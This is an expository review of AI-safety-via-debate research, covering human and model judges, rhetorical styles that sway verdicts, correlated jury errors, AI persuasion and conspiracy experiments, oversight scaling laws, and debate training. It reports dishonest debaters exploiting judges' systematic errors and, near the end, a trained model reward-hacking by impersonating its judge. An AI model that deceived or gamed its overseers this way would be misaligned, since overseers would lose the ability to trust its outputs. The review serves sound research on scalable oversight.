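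An honest surveyor can take the owner outside to see the cracked brickwork, but if the owner had to decide by telephone, a rival could deny that the brick was cracked. Khan and colleagues expect a similar problem in their debates without the quotation tool, because a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They therefore limit their findings to debates with verifiable evidence, and suggest that debaters in other fields would need an equivalent of the quotation tool, such as experimental data in physics.

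Hiding the text from the judge can also hurt the honest debater. The judge cannot look up the context of a misleading quotation, and some true answers depend on the story as a whole rather than on any particular passage. That was a factor in about a quarter of the wrong verdicts on the GPT-4-Turbo debates. The experiments don't show whether hiding the text helps or hurts the honest debater overall, since neither team compared judges who could consult the story during the debate with judges who could not.

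### Judges who already have an opinion

Most judges of real disputes already have some view of the matter, whereas few people have an opinion about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and divided both human and model judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) modelled part of their experiment on this work. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reports that debate did better than consultancy in the 2025 experiment. People gained less from debate in that experiment than in the 2026 one, but they also started out more accurate. The most accurate judges in the 2025 experiment were language models given a persona.

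Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people have only weak opinions, because familiarity with a subject tends to strengthen the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes, and wrote ten questions about each. Every question offers a true statement and a false one that fits a more general false belief about the subject. For example, one false statement is that the United States explored supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up because it was not viable, when in fact it banned such flights. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe this statement too.

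Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued both sides. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates used no hidden text or quotation tool, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest side replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who has never heard of Concorde can't check the honest side's claim.

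The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or rushed. Each person answered a question and rated their confidence, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then answered the question again.

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 41.3% answered the question correctly before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards. The improvement remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Another 80 people questioned a consultant, and their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

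Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether 57.6% is better than guessing

The 16-point rise looks large partly because it starts below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues balanced each group so that about half its members held the true general belief, rather than selecting people for wrong answers, and most of the other groups therefore started near 50%. The debate group happened to start lower, with 38 right answers out of 92. Random guessing would give 38 or fewer right answers about 6% of the time.

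After the debate, 53 of the 92 (57.6%) were right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the result is not distinguishable from 50%. If the debate had simply confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points on average.

But the individual answers don't look like guesses. Only four of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it, when about 19 would have if they had been guessing. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one. Average confidence also rose from 58 to 68, which would be odd if the debate had mainly confused people.

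It is also possible that the debate weakened false beliefs without showing people what was true. The 45 people who began with the false general belief account for 11 of the 15 additional right answers. They went from 20% right to 44%, so most were still wrong after hearing both sides. If the debate had only confused people, the 47 who began with the true general belief would have done worse. They improved from 62% to 70%, but that is only four more people.

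In the same experiment, another 127 people read a debate before discussing it with other participants, and 105 read one before discussing it with two language models. Both groups answered again after the debate but before any discussion, so their answers can be combined with those of the 92. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The confidence interval for the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which excludes 50%.

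Truth therefore had a small advantage in these debates. The pooled rise of ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than the reported 16, because the larger sample started close to 50%. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Even with all 324 people, the difference between the final scores, 58.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could be due to chance, mainly because only 80 people questioned a consultant.

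Combining judges' answers helped a little. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took the majority answer, which was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Voting alone accounts for most of the improvement, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will have a correct majority about 63% of the time. Participants who discussed the debate with others did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

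Accuracy near 59% is far below the 84% and 88% in the experiments with hidden stories. The lack of verified quotations may explain much of the gap, but Carro and colleagues also used shorter debates, ordinary online participants instead of trained judges, and subjects on which people already had beliefs. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. One of their "true" beliefs is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which overstates what the field has achieved. If some answers in the key are wrong or debatable, the measured accuracy will be closer to 50% than it should be.

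### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. The table shows how often each model was right before and after reading a debate when it wasn't told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
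| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven, because the larger models already knew most of the answers. When a judge is already right 90% of the time, a debate can lower the judge's accuracy more than it can raise it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information and less when it has to change an existing belief. This would fit the experiment with hidden stories, in which GPT-4-Turbo as judge improved from 48% to 76%.

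The three small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. The honest side's argument was the same in both orders, so the drop in accuracy is mainly evidence of careless judging and only weak evidence about whether lies are persuasive. Carro's group had earlier found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, so the direction of the bias seems to vary with the format and the judge.

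The researchers also told some models to hold a false general belief, to imitate people with mistaken opinions. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction, so its answer is poor evidence of what would have convinced it without that instruction.

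### How wrong views spread among model judges

In another set of experiments, several model judges read a debate and then discussed it. A bare majority of each panel (two of three judges, or four of seven) began with the same general belief. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, and each judge had a different persona.

In uniform panels, wrong views spread more easily than right ones, although the judges defending the right answer were, if anything, more confident. In panels of three, minority judges who held the correct answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while those who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. With three judges, they gave up correct answers in 18.7% of cases and adopted them in 25.8%. With seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

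Carro and colleagues say that the result from uniform panels could challenge the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence for this is weak. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels is statistically clear only with seven judges, and the difference between true and false minorities in uniform panels of three could be due to chance. The researchers also note that the models may have held the false belief more firmly, even though the instructions had the same form. And the premise concerns opponents with a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but these judges were working together to reach a verdict.

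Conformity had a stronger effect than any difference between true and false views. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges gave way, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Discussion improved accuracy only when the judges differed from one another. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels varied both the models and their personas, so it is unclear which kept wrong views from spreading.

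## Rhetoric that moves judges whichever side uses it

Judges usually recognise a flaw in an argument once someone shows it to them. But a speech's length or expert tone may also sway them, regardless of who is right. If such features decide enough verdicts, a dishonest debater can win even against an opponent who points out every flaw.

To measure how much a rhetorical feature influences judges, an experimenter has to give it to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did this with debates about detective stories.

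### Four styles of accusation

The researchers chose four short mysteries with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, a quiet guest, and the dents her pointed heels left in the carpet are the main clue. One language model accused her, and another accused Colonel Barrow, a noisy guest whose suit has unusually large pockets. In every story, the rival suspect was the innocent character readers had found most suspicious.

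Each side made three speeches: an opening that set out facts favourable to its case, an accusation and a rebuttal. Both models could use anything in the story but could not invent evidence. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to the facts from its opening and fits everything else around them.
- Fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation, which the judge may overlook.
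- Jargon, meaning legal or forensic language that adds no evidence.
- Length, meaning more words and one additional supporting reason.

The side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect used each style equally often. Each story had one unaltered debate and two versions of every altered debate, for a total of 68 debates. The 369 participants, recruited online, each read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was, with a 50-cent bonus for a right answer.

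Across the four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the style (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Only about 75 people judged each style, and no individual effect was statistically significant.

| Who used a style | Judges | First speaker won |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
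| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two rows. The first row fits this estimate less well, because first speakers won slightly more often in the unaltered debates than when they used a style. Only second speakers won more often with one. Chance could explain the discrepancy, since only 72 judges were assigned to the unaltered debates, but the experiment doesn't show whether the styles helped both speakers. The interval also treats the verdicts as independent, although they concern only four stories, so the effect could vary more from story to story than the interval suggests.

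### How often judges named the culprit

Judges named the culprit in 190 of the 369 cases, or 51.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 57%, so truth had no measurable advantage. The styles can't explain the lack of advantage, because judges were right in only 51.4% of the unaltered debates.

The styles did not change overall accuracy because they helped the true side as often as the false one. Judges chose the side using the style in 58.6% of the altered debates, which implies that they were right about 60% of the time when the true side used it and about 43% of the time when the false side did.

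Accuracy near 50% is far below the 84% and 88% judges reached in debates about science-fiction stories. Detective stories are a hard test, because their writers plant misleading clues and the researchers picked the most suspicious innocent character as the rival suspect. The judges also could not question the debaters or ask for another round. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72% were right about a missing quarterback but only 29% about a missing briefcase. Nobody was asked to name the culprit without a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the debates helped or misled people.

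In the necklace story, physical evidence pointed directly to the culprit, and 29 of the 34 people who based their verdict on it were right, compared with four of the other 16. Many who got it wrong reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. Across all four stories, people who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and everyone else 46%. Part of that difference arose because people mostly cited physical evidence in the two easier stories.

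Liu and colleagues also report that speaking order had a large effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order never changed within a story. The true side spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories, which judges found easiest, so the gap may reflect the stories instead of the order. Separating these effects would have required running the same debates in both orders.

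Tests of language models as judges swap the order of two answers to see whether the verdict changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts after the swap, and the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

### Styles that no opponent answered

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original speech, which the judge never saw. Nobody put the jargon into plain words, named the fallacy or replied to the additional reason in the longer speech. The opponent is supposed to be the judge's main protection in a debate, so the 8.6 points probably overstate what these styles would achieve against a competent opponent who could respond to them.

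The researchers also selected the altered debates. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated another version. The result is therefore the effect of examples that had already swayed a judge, not the average effect of jargon or talking at length.

This selection makes the experiment more relevant to AI debaters, because training a system to win also selects whatever sways the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained on a judge's rewards learns to exploit that judge. Training can also try many more versions than these researchers did, and test them on the actual judge, so a trained debater might move verdicts by more than 8.6 points if its opponent did not respond.

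Few judges could tell what was influencing them. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly named the side that used a style, and 11% identified the style. Those who correctly named that side had chosen it as the winner less often than the others had, 48% against 63%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these people recognised the bias and discounted the argument. But they were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and people may find a side more biased because they have just rejected it.

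Spotting the style did not make judges more accurate either. They were right 52% of the time when they had named the side using it and 51% when they had not. This is expected when half of the styled speeches argue for the truth.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments in which anchoring, the framing of a question and hindsight influenced professional judges as well as jurors.

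In Alexander's terms, these styles are symmetric weapons. If both debaters use them equally well, their effects should roughly cancel. They give the liar an advantage only if the honest debater refuses to use them or uses them badly. An honest debater may have reason to refuse some of them, since using a fallacy on purpose means giving the judge a bad reason to believe something true.

### Random and systematic errors

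A judge's errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters a great deal in a debate. A tired judge who misreads a sentence makes a random error, which another judge will probably not repeat. If each judge is right about a given step 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three judges will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

Now suppose that all the judges are wrong about the same one step in every 100 and right about the rest. Each judge is still 99% accurate, but the majority of a thousand judges is wrong about that step every time. Someone who chose steps at random would pick it once in 100 tries, but a liar who can predict it will try to end every dispute there, as she would under perfect play.

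Base-rate neglect, another error found in professional judges, shows how this could work. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, although many people would guess 95%. A debater who wants the judge to believe that a patient is ill could keep the dispute focused on one positive test, without misstating any facts.

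A dishonest debater doesn't need to know the judge's weaknesses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI systems, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system's work contains 100 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. After one round of review and correction, 10 of the easy mistakes and 90 of the hard ones remain, so reviewers will find the remaining mistakes much harder to spot.

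### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

The 2025 UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to convince the judge of a claim, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total.

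If Alice's argument for a false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, Bob can mark the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers. But when her claim is true, he can also overturn correct answers. Alice therefore needs an argument that would still succeed if any small set of judgements went against her. A surveyor who relies only on cracked brickwork could lose if Bob marked the questions about cracks. She would do better if she could also point to a sloping floor and doors that no longer close.

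If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust in this way. Some true claims will have no such argument, just as some have no argument that meets the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

The rule also requires someone to decide which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong about very few of the questions they normally face but most of the strange ones that trained debaters lead them to. Those strange questions could be a tiny fraction of the ones people normally face, so a low error rate in everyday life would not guarantee a low error rate in debates.

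Bob's whole set of marked questions would be far too large to write out. The researchers therefore borrow from cross-examination and ask a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, whether to reject each judgement as it comes up. They can then test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the researchers don't yet know how to let him do it step by step.

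One commenter also pointed out that the questions relevant to a dispute may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every judgement that Alice needs. Another asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no answer key. According to the replies, researchers can sometimes compare ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams who take more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until it began to interfere with useful work, then lower it a little. The second method limits protection to what developers can tolerate, which may be less than safety requires.

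### Why adding judges may not help

A jury is a more familiar remedy. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) among work on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries. Juries correct random errors well. They also correct systematic errors made by only a minority of their members, but not errors that most members share.

A majority vote can magnify such an error. Suppose a case is otherwise evenly balanced, and a debater's style gives each juror a 58.6% chance of choosing the debater's side, as in the detective debates. If 25 jurors vote independently, the majority will choose that side about 81% of the time, because the style pushes every juror in the same direction.

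Language models that serve as judges share many of their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how the benefit of voting shrinks as errors become correlated. It implies that *K* judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for all-Qwen3 juries on one test set. At 0.95, nine judges are worth about 1.05 independent ones. The MiniMax juries had correlations of about 0.7, which makes nine judges worth about 1.4.

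Mixing different models in a jury barely improved accuracy in *SLMJury*. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. These juries assessed ordinary answers, with no debater trying to exploit their common weaknesses. A debater could look for the errors that a majority of the judges share and concentrate on those.

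### Persuasion without an opponent

Much larger experiments have measured how well language models persuade people when nobody argues back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

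Supplying a lot of information was the most effective approach. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

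But the models also became less accurate when they gave more information. In a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to focus on facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Selecting the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive had a similar but smaller effect, making open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowering their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

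The false claims do not seem to have caused the gain. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Listeners apparently responded to the quantity of information and gave false claims about as much weight as true ones. Being false does not make a claim more persuasive, but false claims can be easier to produce, and they do not hurt the liar's case when there is no opponent.

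A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

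The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Forty-three debaters returned for two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

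This is encouraging for debate, because experimenters can give both sides the same word limit. Neither debater can then win simply by saying more, as one side could in the detective debates with the longer speeches. But a liar can still fill the allowance with false claims that take longer to refute than to make. These experiments also don't show whether true conclusions are easier to defend, because political opinions have no established correct answers.

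### The same model arguing for and against a conspiracy

Conspiracy theories are a better test because most are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the model arguing against the theory was nearly always on the true side.

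The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued for, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

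When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. Standard GPT-4o made false claims 22.8% of the time when arguing for a theory and 4.5% of the time when arguing against one, yet it was about equally persuasive in both cases. Participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, though the researchers' pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite.

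One difference in truth's favour does not appear in the averages. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that there might be some truth in it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting theories by about two thirds and hardly affected its success in refuting them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead as it presented accurate facts. Among comparable conversations in which it argued its assigned side, the true side led by only 3.1 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero. A language model can still mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts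 side by side, much as the dishonest debater does in Kovařík and Carey's model.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This is a truth advantage of a sort, but it comes from the model's tendency to avoid misleading people, not from people's ability to recognise a lie. A debate can't rely on that tendency, because it has to work even when one debater is willing to lie.

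People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than nine points, and chance could explain the increase. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations when they might spread something false. Judges who had to defend their verdicts in public might also be more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

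### What an opponent adds

Costello and colleagues also tried to correct the beliefs of participants who had heard the misleading model argue for a theory. After the final ratings, they told these participants that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its original level. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below.

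A reply can therefore more than undo the effect of a misleading argument. But this reply had advantages that an honest debater lacks. The researchers vouched for it, it came last, and the misleading model could not respond. In a debate, the dishonest side can also claim to be correcting its opponent.

Direct comparisons between debate and a single adviser are closer to the real case. Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 10 percentage points more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs, but for sceptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. On climate change, accuracy was 3.8 points higher with debate, even though the single adviser could choose which side to argue and was right 92.5% of the time.

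An opponent may help mainly by showing the judge where to look. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, which tested model judges on code and logic, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the scores. The post recommends checking whether the judge treats a critique as a prompt to verify something or simply as testimony. A judge who verifies the critic's claim has less reason to care how expert the critic sounds.

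Repeating the 64 altered detective debates with opponents who could read and answer the rewritten speeches would show how much of the 8.6 points remains.

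## Whether more skilled debaters help or hurt the true side

A more skilled debater can find more flaws in an opponent's case, but can also invent lies that are harder to refute. The truth advantage grows with skill only if the honest side gains more than the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues saw this in debates about stories the judge could not read, where the most persuasive debaters gained the most from arguing for the right answer. The result may not hold when the judge has no verified quotations.

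Testing whether more skilled debaters help or hurt the true side takes thousands of debates, far more than people can judge, so researchers mostly use a language model as the judge. They usually choose one weaker than the debaters, to stand in for a person supervising a stronger system. They also choose problems with known answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

### Stronger models as debaters

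*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared five debaters on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

The researchers rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a measure of skill. On their version, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 61% of the time. Each debater got one rating for arguing the correct side and another for arguing the incorrect side, and the gap between the two is that debater's truth advantage.

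All five debaters did better when they argued the correct side. The advantage of being on that side grew slightly with skill when debaters had an article to quote from, but showed no clear trend when they didn't. Better debaters also made the judge somewhat more accurate, mainly on the tasks with articles, though the effect was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

These ratings are weak evidence about refutation, because each debater wrote a single opening argument without seeing its opponent's. The developers had also trained the models to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying.

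The honest side sometimes loses because the judge reasons badly, even when the honest debater has found the flaw in the other side's argument. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that list facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and rules, and ask what follows. The researchers made each false answer by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct reasoning, so the honest debater had a definite error to point to. In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw.

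In the hidden-story debates, wrong verdicts most often occurred because the honest debater failed to show the judge the key passage, so more skill would have helped. It would have helped much less in the logic puzzles, where the judge often chose the wrong side even with the flaw in front of it.

The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer. In two other debates, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. A more skilled dishonest debater could use both tactics more often.

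Models differ in much more than debating skill, so training a single model to debate is a cleaner test. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about stories hidden from the judge. They measured the skill of each version of the model by its win rate against other versions. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that debate was the only format they tested in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters got stronger. The team had also trained its judge to be well calibrated. The AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to.

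### When the overseer falls behind

If the debaters improve and the judge does not, the gap in ability between them widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how such a gap affects oversight in general. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measured how skill at such games depends on a system's general ability. They described this skill as flat while a system is too weak to play properly, then rising in proportion to general ability, and levelling off once the system has mastered the game.

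They applied this to debate and three other games: Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), a game about backdoors in computer code, and a wargame. They calculated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, a player with that lead should score about 91% of the points. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. These rates fell further when the overseen system was even stronger.

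Debate did best, but its projected failure rate of almost half makes it a poor safeguard. The ranking is also hard to interpret, because some of these games may be harder for the overseer even when both players are equally able. The figures assume a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues projected them from fitted curves rather than counting outcomes in real chains.

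### When a critic helps the judge

A judge who is less capable than the debaters can still benefit from what they know. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when this happens on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, offers a solution and argues for it. A critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker judge, who can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argues without a critic.

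The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many more points judges scored with debate than with consultancy. It also shows how often, among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had checked the solution for itself instead of summarising what the debaters said.

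| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

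Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the last two. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and the researchers consider this estimate more reliable.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to accept the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both conditions. But they studied only five pairings, and both conditions were missing from the same two, so their results don't show which condition matters more.

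Another result bears on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems but scored 76% to 91% when classifying solutions. This was equally true where debate failed, so it isn't enough that criticising is easier than solving. The critic must also know something that the judge would not have worked out alone.

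Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved. Judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later rebuttals.

Neither side had to argue for something it believed to be false, and both could win. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same research, the team agreed that this form of debate is not adversarial. The experiment therefore shows that a more knowledgeable critic can help a judge, but it does not show that a judge can withstand a skilled liar.

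### Training debaters to win

Training can teach debaters to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, so the model can learn to exploit the judge that rewards it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests whether an opponent prevents this.

In one experiment, a single Gemini model is trained to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice answers a difficult competition maths problem, and Bob writes a short critique. A smaller Gemini model, which stays fixed during training, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The judge solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it.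 The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Which of them is the honest debater depends on whether Alice's answer is right.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. When the researchers rewarded Alice for matching the true answers, her accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Debate's gain of about two percentage points is modest, and the comparison with true answers comes from a single training run.

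The researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more of Alice's solutions while fewer of them were correct. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is useful in practice because without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

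Slower learning may explain some of this delay. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Even late in debate training, though, her solutions didn't show the impersonation that was nearly universal without a critic.

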